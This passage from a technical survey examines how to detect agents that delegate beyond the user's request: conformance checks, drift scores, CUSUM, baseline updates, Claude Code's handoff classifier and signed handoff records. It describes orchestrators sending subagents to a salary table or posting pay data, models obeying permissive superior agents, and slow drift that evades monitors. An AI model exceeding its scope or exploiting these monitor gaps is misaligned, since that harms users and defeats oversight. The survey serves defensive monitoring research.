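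They tested it on 120 tasks with 25 combinations of agent software and language model. On average, the agents completed 43.2% of tasks on their own and 73.1% with the controller. Wang, Zheng and Wei also had a language model examine the failures and separate two kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Agent alone | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Took a wrong path, such as skipping a step | 12.9% of runs | 5.6% |
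| Chose an acceptable path but did a step wrongly | 38.1% of runs | 17.0% |

By this count, about three-quarters of the workflow errors in the agents' unaided runs happened on an acceptable path. As in run D, a check on the order of steps would have missed these errors. The proportions depend on the language model's judgment, and the tasks tested single agents following procedures, not orchestrators. Still, the results suggest that cases like run D are not rare.

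Wang, Zheng and Wei prove that their compiler preserves the permitted paths when it converts its first interpretation of the instructions into a graph, but they can't guarantee that the interpretation was right. One airline task required the agent to cancel every reservation that met certain conditions. The graph didn't represent the repetition, and agents using it often cancelled only one reservation. The controller did worse than the unaided agent on that task in 24 of the 25 combinations. A written model of the sales task that allowed exactly one READ would cause a similar problem in run B.

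### Rules about order

An operator can write a few constraints and allow everything else, instead of specifying a complete path. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) describes this approach, called *declarative* process mining, and its best-known language, DECLARE. Common constraints include *precedence* (B may happen only after A), *response* (if A happens, B must eventually follow) and *mutual exclusion* (A and B cannot both happen).

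Four constraints for the sales task might be:

1. **Response:** After every WRITE, a CHECK must follow.
2. **Precedence:** DELIVER may happen only after a CHECK.
3. **Mutual exclusion:** PAY and POST may not both happen in one run.
4. **Argument:** A READ subagent may open only files in the sales folder.

| Run | 1. Response | 2. Precedence | 3. Exclusion | 4. Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
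| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Run C satisfies the second constraint because it never delivers anything. *AGENTCAP*'s prerequisites have the same gap, as noted earlier. The first constraint closes the gap, but software can't report a violation until the run ends, because a CHECK might still come, and by then the post has already gone out.

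Several systems apply constraints like these to agents' tool calls. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language both to evaluate finished runs and to block calls during a run. In one of its examples, two runs have the same prompt and the same correct answer but follow different sequences of steps, which grading only the answer would miss. In *MENTOR* (2026), rules can also depend on results, so a booking counts only if the booking tool confirmed it, and the system can require successful completion before the agent stops. A rule that required a successful CHECK would be stronger than one that only required a CHECK subagent to start.

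Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the necessary information. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets rules query a tool's current state, such as whether a customer's order can still be changed. For delegation, a similar query could check whether the user had approved a broader task.

The fourth constraint catches run D, but it concerns a file rather than the order of steps. It is nearly the same as the earlier limit by resource and has the same drawbacks.

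### Parallel subagents

So far each run has been a single sequence, but subagents often work at the same time. Suppose two READ subagents each open a file and then close it, and the process model is OPEN followed by CLOSE, repeated one or more times. If the subagents overlap, the log might be OPEN, OPEN, CLOSE, CLOSE. The best alignment has two mismatches and the fitness is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, even though both subagents did what they should.

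Treating each subagent as a separate case fixes this example but can duplicate events. If WRITE combines the results of both READ subagents, it belongs to both cases, so the log has to include it twice. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) gives the standard names for these distortions, *divergence* for mixing unrelated behavior in one case and *convergence* for duplicating an event across cases.

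In an *object-centric* event log, each event can refer to several objects, such as the run, the subagent and the file, rather than belonging to only one case. The OCEL 2.0 format, described in *OCEL 2.0 Resources* (2024), also records relationships between objects, such as one subagent starting another. An analyst could then follow either the subagents or the files through a run.

This approach seems well suited to delegation, but the evidence is still missing. Vu and colleagues leave parallel agents for future work, and Dorsch and colleagues do the same for object-centric mining of multi-agent systems.

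### The cost of computing alignments

Finding the best alignment can require searching a very large number of paths. Schwanen and van der Aalst show how the difficulty depends on the kind of process model:

| Process model | Difficulty of finding the best alignment |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, with no parallel branches | Polynomial |
| Nested blocks (a *process tree*), each label used once | Polynomial |
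| Process tree with repeated labels | NP-complete |
| General workflow that can always finish, with at most one token in each place | PSPACE-complete |

In the polynomial cases, computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. For the other two, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The discovered sales model is one of the polynomial cases because it has no parallel branches.

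Alignment is difficult when a model combines parallel branches with repeated labels, as a detailed model of several identical READ subagents would. Giving each subagent its own labels, such as OPEN-1 and OPEN-2, would make alignment easier. But the numbers would be arbitrary, so the software would need a way to decide which subagent in a new run was number 1.

These are worst cases, and many agent runs are too short for them to matter. For longer runs, an operator could check each agent separately. *Compositional Conformance Checking of Nested Petri Nets and Event Logs* (Mecheraoui, Carrasquel and Lomazova, 2020) proves that for one type of multi-agent model, checking the fitness of the whole is equivalent to checking the fitness of each component. An orchestrator with twenty subagents would then need twenty-one small comparisons instead of one large one, provided the log records which agent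 performed each step.

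## Gradual change against a fixed or moving baseline

The methods described so far mostly judge one run at a time, but drift can also build up so slowly that no single step or run looks wrong. Suppose an agent prepares the sales summary every month. At first its subagents mostly read files. A year later they write files more often, post more messages and start more subagents of their own. The operator permits each of these actions, so a check for broken rules finds nothing.

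In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) argues that rule checks can't reveal this kind of drift and proposes a score that compares an agent's behavior with a snapshot taken when the operator authorized the agent.

### What rule verdicts can reveal

Let τ be a trace, and let g(τ) be the rule checker's verdict: 1 if any step breaks a rule, 0 if none does. Let A₀ be the set of traces the operator expected when authorising the agent. Whether a trace belongs to A₀ can depend on the whole trace, such as the share of steps that write files. Fernandez assumes that the checker compares individual actions with fixed rules and never consults A₀. The theorem states that if A₀ contains some traces but not all of them, no function f satisfies:

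f(g(τ)) = 1 exactly when τ is in A₀

The proof uses two traces that break no rule, one inside A₀ and one outside it. Both have g = 0, so f(0) would have to be 1 for the first trace and 0 for the second.

Fernandez's proof requires a rule-abiding trace outside A₀, but the theorem's conditions don't guarantee that one exists. Suppose an agent has two tools, read and delete. The only rule prohibits deleting, and the operator expects exactly the runs without a deletion. A₀ contains some traces but not all, as the theorem requires. Because the expected traces are the same as the rule-abiding ones, the verdict always shows whether a trace is in A₀. Fernandez takes an unexpected trace, replaces each prohibited action with a permitted one, and assumes that the result is still unexpected. In this example, replacing the deletions produces an expected trace.

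The theorem is correct with the missing condition added, and most real deployments probably meet that condition. For instance, the redundancy ranking described earlier obeyed both written limits but had nothing to do with the user's request. Zero violations therefore show that an agent stayed in scope only if the rules match the scope exactly.

Fernandez claims that every practical enforcement system checks actions one at a time. Rules about the order of steps are an exception, and so are delegation budgets, which add up what a whole chain has used. An operator could also prohibit runs in which more than 40% of steps write files. That rule would catch one kind of gradual drift, but only if the operator thought of it beforehand.

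Zero violations can also mean that nothing has tested the rules. Fernandez's earlier *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes "deviation collapse", in which a filter removes every risky request before it reaches the rule checker, so the checker never has anything to refuse even though it works.

### A score for gradual drift

Fernandez builds the snapshot from an initial period, which lasts 50 steps in the experiments. It holds the share of steps that used each tool, along with the mean and standard deviation of delegation depth. The snapshot never changes. Later behavior gets the score:

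D = 0.40 × J + 0.35 × R + 0.25 × L

- **J** is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current tool shares and those in the snapshot.
- **R** is the average risk of the tools used, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the operator sets in advance.
- **L** is the change in average depth, divided by twice the snapshot's standard deviation and capped at 1.

The software then smooths the score, giving the newest value a weight of 15% and the previous smoothed value 85%.

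*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how much two sets of shares differ. If P and Q are the two sets and M is their average, then:

J = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

J is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no tools in common. In one of Fernandez's simulations, the shares of low-, medium- and high-risk tools change from 75%, 20% and 5% to 15%, 75% and 10%. The averages are 45%, 47.5% and 7.5%. The first sum is 0.274 and the second is 0.298, so J is about 0.29 bits. After weighting, this large change in tool use adds only 0.11 to the score, a little over half of Fernandez's 0.20 threshold.

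R measures the current level of risk, not how much it has changed. An agent whose authorised work has an average risk of 0.6 would get 0.21 from this term alone, so it would cross the threshold without drifting. Subtracting the snapshot's average risk would fix this. L also needs an adjustment when every baseline step has the same depth, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is then zero.

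The table shows the score for the four sales runs, with run A as the snapshot. The score counts only the subagents' steps, treats CHECK as reading, and uses Fernandez's risk values of 0.10 for reading, 0.50 for writing and 0.60 for sending. The standard deviation of depth is set to 0.5, and there is no smoothing.

| Run | J | R | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 |
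| C | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| D | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.08 |

Only run C crosses the threshold. Run B scores slightly lower than run A because the extra read reduces its average risk. Run D has the same score as run A, since reading the pay table and reading the sales file use the same tool.

Fernandez proves that, under certain conditions, the score computed from a trace approaches a true value as the number of steps grows. That true value comes from the same formula as the score, and Fernandez acknowledges that how closely it approximates distance from A₀ depends on how well the snapshot captures what the operator originally expected.

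### What the simulations measured

Fernandez simulated three kinds of drift for 300 steps each, starting at step 50. The comparison detector in the last column measures only divergence in tool use, and its baseline is the agent's recent history.

| Drift | Rule violations | Step at which score crosses 0.20 | Delay after onset | Final score | Final score, moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
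| Riskier mix of tools | 0 | 256 | 206 | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| Depth rises from 1 to 5 | 0 | 130 | 80 | 0.389 | 0.201 |
| Shift in context, with riskier tools | 0 | 258 | 208 | 0.213 | 0.295 |

The simulation was designed to produce no violations, since the agent had no prohibited tools and the rules allowed a depth of 10. The runs therefore illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

The abstract gives detection times of 9 to 258 steps after onset, but the 258 counts from the start of the run, so that delay was 208 steps. The delays are long partly because the score averages over the whole run. In the first scenario, the tool shares in the last 50 steps imply an average risk of 0.448, but the paper reports 0.3465, which is close to the average over all 300 steps. The normal early steps dilute the later ones, so a score based only on recent steps would probably react sooner.

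When Fernandez extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the score crossed the threshold at steps 794, 336 and 802. In both the shorter and longer runs, it crossed about 30% of the way through the drift period for rising depth and about 80% for the other two. The simulation therefore seems to have spread the same change over more steps, and the score responded to how far the agent had drifted, not how long it had been drifting.

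The 0.20 threshold leaves little room for error. In the first scenario, the segment before the drift already scores 0.154, compared with 0.217 at the end. Fernandez doesn't report the false positive rate, which is how often an agent that never drifts crosses the threshold.

A random sampler, not a language model, also chose the tools in these runs. Fernandez repeated the test in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, but a mock model again chose the tools by sampling. Over six random seeds, the score crossed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began. In a third test, Fernandez sent events through n8n, a workflow tool, and the score took nine steps after the shift to cross a higher threshold of 0.30. These tests show that the software can run inside agent frameworks, but they provide little evidence about how real orchestrators drift.

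Studies in this area often use simulations. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this number comes from 847 simulated workflows.

The comparison with a moving baseline is also inconclusive. The moving-baseline detector ended with a higher raw score in two of the three scenarios, which Fernandez attributes to its baseline adapting to the drift, not to better detection. Its score in the first scenario fell from 0.388 at step 261 to 0.270 at the end, which is consistent with a baseline that had adapted to some of the change. But the two detectors score drift on different scales, so comparing their raw scores doesn't show which is better. A fair test would set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate and compare how long each detector takes to flag the drift.

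Fernandez's score did much better when depth increased, but the other detector doesn't use depth. The result supports recording depth whether the operator uses a fixed or a moving baseline.

### How moving and fixed baselines fail

A moving baseline can miss gradual drift. Suppose average delegation depth rises by 0.01 with every run, and a detector raises an alarm when depth is 0.5 above the average of the previous 30 runs. That average is always 0.155 below the current depth, so the alarm never sounds. With a baseline fixed at the start, the alarm sounds after about 50 runs.

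*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a related result for sudden, lasting changes. A baseline that covers the previous w observations contains only changed behavior once w observations have passed since the change. The chance of an alarm then returns to the ordinary false alarm rate, even though the change persists. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the change affects only their average.

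Fixed baselines can cause false alarms when an agent's behavior should change. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, agents learned new answers to questions whose correct answers changed over time. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms about this legitimate learning, while moving limits mostly didn't. But the moving limits also largely missed an agent that gradually shifted to planted answers over 800 steps. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all genuine learning and also catch every adversary.

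A fixed baseline can become almost useless when the agent's model changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of Llama's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

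Smaller changes may matter much less. Naagarajan and Streif took an agent that handled airline customer service and changed only how randomly its model chose words. The monitor's AUROC was 0.818 before the change, 0.793 after it with the old baseline, and 0.814 after recalibration. AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks runs, though, so the accuracy of alarms at the old threshold may have fallen more than the AUROC did.

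A new task can cause false alarms too. If the user starts asking for sales net of staff commission, a baseline that records which files READ subagents open would flag every run.

### Adding up small changes

A *change-point test* looks for the moment when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard one. Course notes from Auburn University recommend it mainly for gradual shifts. The simpler Shewhart chart compares each new observation with fixed limits, whereas CUSUM adds up small departures from the expected average:

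S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ is the baseline average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at 0 and can't go below it. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. JMP, a statistics program, sets k by default to half the size of the shift the user wants to detect, according to its documentation.

Suppose the sales agent runs every day. In the baseline, four runs out of five reach a depth of 1 and the fifth reaches a depth of 2, so the average is 1.2. The operator wants to detect a rise to 1.8, so they set k to 0.3. A run with depth 2 adds 0.5 to the sum and a run with depth 1 subtracts 0.5. The threshold is 1.2.

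| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The alarm sounds at the ninth run. None of these runs is unusual on its own, because depth 2 also occurs in the baseline, but the frequency of depth 2 has changed.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes the two usual measures of such a test. The *average run length to false alarm* is the average time before an alarm when nothing has changed. The *expected detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. If the sales runs are independent, a false alarm comes after 135 runs on average. If four runs in five start reaching depth 2, the average delay is about 4.5 runs. Raising the threshold to 1.7 increases these averages to 560 and about 6.1 runs.

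CUSUM still needs a baseline average, μ. Helm and colleagues point out that if μ comes from a moving window, a slow enough change never builds up in the sum. If μ is fixed, legitimate changes build up along with drift.

Dubey used CUSUM on live agents with real tools. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts features of the agent's next step, such as its text, the model's uncertainty and the tool it uses. CUSUM adds up unusually large prediction errors. In four of the five sets of runs with abrupt goal changes, the monitor caught 66% to 86% of those changes.

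But slow goal drift evaded every monitor of this type that Dubey tested, probably because the network predicts each step from the previous ones. If those steps have already drifted a little, the prediction drifts too, so part of the baseline in effect moves with the agent and little error accumulates.

The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. On an outside collection of 1,882 runs, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. 61% of the failed runs there ended within three steps of going wrong. Dubey's labels mark failures such as loops and tool errors, so the results don't measure how well CUSUM detects handoffs outside scope.

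Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, estimated how large a change has to be before detectors such as CUSUM can find it. The simulations tracked whether a model's answers were correct over 100 turns, starting from 80% accuracy. With one conversation, the detectors caught the change within 33 turns 80% of the time only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

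Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A run with three or four handoffs therefore provides very little evidence about whether the rate of handoffs has changed, and an operator would do better to combine many runs of the same task.

Şenol also found that when models kept the full conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions didn't get harder. The decline began before a detector could establish a baseline, and combining runs doesn't solve this. Any snapshot of an agent's first steps can likewise already include drift. For example, the envelope rule accepted run D because its first subagent opened the pay table.

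### Updating a baseline

Helm and colleagues' monitors measure only behavior. An operator can also record which changes someone approved and use that record to decide when to change the baseline.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a system for financial institutions. It compares an agent's written reasoning with a certified baseline. When the underlying model changes, the system suspends the agent and discards the baseline. The agent can return only after new tests have produced a new baseline and threshold. The system also stores a hash of each approved system prompt and suspends the agent if the prompt in use doesn't match.

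An operator could adapt this to delegation as follows:

1. **Save the baseline as a numbered version.** Record the model, prompts, tools, permissions and task description it applies to.
2. **Check for changes before each run.** If any of these details has changed without approval, raise an alarm and keep the old baseline.
3. **Build a new version after an approved change.** Use only runs made after the change that someone has confirmed are within scope, and set a new threshold.
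4. **Keep the old versions.** Compare each new one with the first as well as with the one before it.

As with the envelope rule, approval has to come from someone entitled to widen the task.

Runs need to be confirmed before they update the baseline because automatic updates can make a detector treat the behavior it should catch as normal. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this with monitors for robots. The monitor flagged only 29% of failures when every attempt at a task could update its alarm threshold, compared with 94% when only successful attempts could. The second rule also raised the false positive rate from 0.5% to 8.2%. Success would be the wrong condition for updating a delegation drift baseline, since an agent can complete a job perfectly while exceeding its scope.

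The new threshold also has to suit the sample sizes being compared. For their most sensitive agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the average of 500 approved runs with the average of the latest 100. Splitting the approved runs into two halves and measuring how much their averages usually differ gives a threshold that is too low, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. In their simulation, that threshold flagged about 90% of the most sensitive agents that hadn't drifted. Drawing repeated samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs corrected this.

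With the corrected threshold, all seven agents that had drifted triggered alarms, and none of the ten others did. The test used artificial data and a large shift, so it mainly shows that the calculation works.

The system's response to an alarm depends on how far the drift measure exceeds the threshold. If the measure is at most 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. If it is higher, or the review takes too long, the system takes the agent offline. For delegation, an operator might want to stop some handoffs immediately, however small the overall drift, such as one that sends salaries to a widely shared channel.

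Comparing the latest version with the first shows when small, separately approved changes have added up to a large one. If a monthly report gains one data source every quarter and someone approves each addition, each new baseline looks much like the last, but after two years the report uses eight extra sources. The user may want all eight, but the comparison gives someone a chance to ask.

A model provider can update its model without the operator doing anything, sometimes without leaving a record, so Narayanan and Nagaraj's system regularly queries the provider's software for the version in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a detector finds a lasting change in conditions, the operator may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it. If many unrelated tasks shift on the same day, a model update is a more likely explanation than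 drift in every task.

Rebuilding the baseline takes time, and Narayanan and Nagaraj allow no exceptions for their two most sensitive groups of agents. An operator who can't suspend an agent that long could let it continue under written limits, with a person reviewing its handoffs, until it has enough confirmed runs for a new baseline.

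## Checking the content of each handoff

The drift score in the last section couldn't distinguish run D from run A. Rules about files can distinguish them, but they missed the orchestrator that asked for a redundancy ranking using only permitted sales files. To catch both cases, a detector has to compare the orchestrator's instructions to the subagent with the user's request.

### The instruction in the user's place

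A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would be, so an out-of-scope job looks authorised to the subagent. Suppose the orchestrator in run D tells the READ subagent to open the employee pay table and return the totals, and READ does exactly that. A monitor that compares READ's actions with its instruction finds nothing wrong. The table shows what a careful reader would find by comparing each subagent's actions with its instruction, and by comparing the instructions with the user's request. It assumes that every subagent followed its instruction.

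| Run | Actions compared with the subagent's instruction | Instructions compared with the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| A | Match | Match |
| B | Match | Match |
| C | Match | Mismatch at PAY and POST |
| D | Match | Mismatch at READ |

Run B passes because the replacement file still serves the task, even though the user never mentioned it. Making both comparisons also helps locate a fault. If the orchestrator had told READ to open the sales file and READ had opened the pay table by mistake, the mismatch would be in the middle column.

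The user's request is sometimes lost before anyone can make the second comparison. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator may pass on only part of the task, and the subagent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call, but nothing in the call connects the action to the original request.

Models may also behave differently when another agent gives the orders. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 hazardous tasks to GPT-5. It fully carried out 22.5% of them when it received them directly, and 61.2% when it was the subordinate of a more permissive agent. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts a task as fully carried out if the subordinate does everything it was instructed to do, even if the agent above had already removed the harmful part.

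### What auto mode reads

Claude Code's auto mode compares handoffs with the user's request. A second language model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". According to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default.

In the design that Anthropic describes, the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and subagent launches. It does not review file reads, searches or edits inside the project. If the pay table in run D were a local file, READ could therefore open it without review, and only a check on the handoff could prevent that.

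The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so that this text can't lead the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, since planted instructions usually enter through web pages and files. Leaving this material in made the classifier miss more overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

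The classifier is prompted to judge an action by its real effect, not its wording, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. The prompt also contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions and a description of the systems the operator trusts. Operators can edit all three.

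This is the two-stage classifier from the earlier discussion of false positives. The first stage is a fast filter that outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. In the second stage, the model rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

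### Checks at both ends of a handoff

The classifier first checks a handoff when the orchestrator tries to start a subagent. The instruction is still one of the orchestrator's tool calls, and the classifier can compare it with the real user's messages. In run D, it would compare the request to summarise fourth-quarter sales with a call that sends a subagent to the pay table. It can deny the handoff before READ starts.

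The second check happens when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because a subagent that started with a proper instruction may have read a file containing a planted one. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the result but still passes the result to the orchestrator. By then, the salary figures in run C would already be in the Slack channel. In runs C and D, the orchestrator that receives the warning is the agent that caused the drift.

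An orchestrator could start a subagent with a harmless instruction and change the job later. Claude Code now covers this case too, because the classifier reviews each message to another agent before delivery.

Deeper handoffs are harder to check. Subagents run the same checks on their own handoffs, but when WRITE starts the posting subagent in run C, the instruction in WRITE's user position came from the orchestrator. Anthropic's description of the design doesn't specify whether the check also includes the original request. If the request is left out and the orchestrator had told WRITE to "share the summary with the team", the post would look authorised.

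### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic also tested the classifier on synthetic attempts to send data out. The table shows those results alongside the error rates given earlier. All the figures are for a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
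| Real overeager actions | 52 | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

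In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but found something that looked like approval. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history by force. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change made the results worse overall.

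The same mistake can happen with handoffs. If the user in run D had said "use whatever finance data you need", a classifier might accept that as permission to open the pay table. Two careful people could disagree about whether the user meant to allow that.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, as they grew tired or bored.

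The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The experiment also doesn't include a false positive rate. It supports using the classifier instead of routine clicking, but doesn't show how either compares with someone reading each request closely.

These figures are for actions in general, and Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for its handoff checks. Handoffs could be harder to judge than commands. A command shows exactly what will run, but the agent receiving a handoff has yet to plan the work.

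More context might help the classifier. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On new attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. For the sales task, the equivalent would be to specify which files contain salaries, because an instruction to "total column F in staff_07.xlsx" doesn't show whether that file does.

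A direct test of handoff checks could borrow a method from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026). At each point in a legitimate task where the agent could act, *Ajar* presents the defence with calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones the defence would allow. This reveals weaknesses that an ordinary run would hide because the agent never tried those calls. A version for delegation could present the classifier with a PAY handoff at every step of run A, along with legitimate handoffs such as the second READ in run B.

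### Turning instructions into rules

Auto mode leaves most of the user's scope to the classifier's judgment. *AgentTracer* (2026) first uses the user's request and a knowledge base of operations to produce a structured list of what the request authorises, including the targets of each operation and points to check along the way. It then describes the agent's tool calls in the same terms and looks for calls outside the list. In the sales task, reading would be permitted, but the pay table would be the wrong target. This resembles the earlier limit by resource, except that software writes a new limit for each request, so the limit will be wrong if the software misinterprets the request.

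Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extract rules from an agent's existing instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, examines finished runs as follows:

1. It converts the run to a standard form containing the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the sequence of messages and calls.
2. A language model extracts rules that the text states explicitly, such as which steps must come first and which arguments a tool accepts. It also uses the user's request to predict a plan and, where it has enough information, the final state of the system.
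3. Language models compare the run with each group of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any critical check.

In one run, an airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones and got full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex gave the run 85, partly because the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through.

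The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of all 140 Claude runs and usually did no harm. In seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without doing a required identity check, which is a rarer problem but deserves more attention.

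People reviewed 13 of the violations AgentPex had flagged and found them all correct. They reviewed only two evaluations that it had passed, so we learn little about what it misses. One of its scores predicted which runs had failed at their task with an AUROC of 0.680, and a threshold of 65 flagged 48% of the failed runs. Checking a run took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, at an estimated cost of two cents.

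These were single agents talking to customers, not orchestrators with subagents. To use AgentPex on delegation, an operator would have to decide whose instructions supply the rules. If the rules come from the READ subagent's instruction in run D, the predicted plan includes opening the pay table, and READ scores well for opening it. If they come from the user's request, the plan probably includes only the sales file, so opening the pay table counts as a departure. The predicted plan matters here because the user never stated a rule about salaries that AgentPex could extract.

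### A signed record of each handoff

All of these checks need a reliable copy of both the request and the instruction. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) designed such a record for teams with no orchestrator, in which each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another. Every message contains the user's original task, the work completed so far and the work remaining, so even the last agent in a long chain receives the original task.

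Each agent signs its message and includes a hash of the previous one, much as Patil's tokens do. An auditor can examine the record later in two steps:

1. Ordinary software checks the signatures and hashes, the task identifier, the deadline and the list of permitted agents. It also checks that the recipient of each message sent the next one.
2. A language model reads a summary of each step: what the agent was to do, what it chose to do itself, what it produced and what it handed on. The model then names the agent most likely to have misbehaved.

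For run D, a record like this would show whether the orchestrator told READ to open the pay table, which Mishra and Sharad's event log did not show.

Laws and colleagues tested the auditor with GPT-6.1 Sol on teams of four agents, one of which misbehaved. Averaged over 13 kinds of misbehavior, the agents it blamed included the right one 98% of the time. Precision averaged 83%, mainly because the auditor blames both the sender and the recipient when a signature or hash is broken. In the nine kinds where the language model had to pick one agent, it was right about 97% of the time on average and 83% in the worst case, compared with 25% for a random choice.

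These results don't show that the auditor could detect an attack. Laws and colleagues told it that one had occurred and asked who was responsible, so the tests didn't measure how often it would report an attack in a clean run. They intend it for cases where the user already suspects a problem. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On seven kinds of misbehavior, the auditor identified the right agent 96% of the time with their prompt, but 64% with one adapted from research on ordinary failures.

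### Loss of intent along a chain

Even agents that try to follow instructions can lose some of the user's meaning at each handoff. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a simple formula for the total. If each handoff loses a share ε of the intent, then after k handoffs the share lost is:

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If each handoff lost a hypothetical 3% of what remained, five handoffs would lose 14% in total (1 − 0.97⁵) and ten would lose 26%.

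*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses 1,012 recorded runs of five multi-agent systems to estimate how often handoffs go off target. The runs were labeled for coordination failures, such as an agent abandoning its task or ignoring what another agent had told it. Each label covered a whole run, so the paper derives a rate per handoff from the number of handoffs in each run, allowing each system its own background level of failure. The estimated rate is about 6.1%, or one in sixteen handoffs. It falls to 2.3% when only task derailment and ignored input are counted.

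With those rates, the formula gives a loss of 27% or 11% over five handoffs. Neither figure measures the rate of delegation drift, since an agent can ignore a colleague's message while staying within scope.

The formula also assumes that handoffs fail independently, which implies that runs with more handoffs should fail more often. He tested this prediction on five systems, and only Magentic clearly fit it. There was weaker evidence for it in a second system, and in the other three the number of handoffs barely varied. The Magentic result is ambiguous, because a run that has gone wrong tends to loop and so produces more handoffs. He acknowledges that this makes the estimated loss too high.

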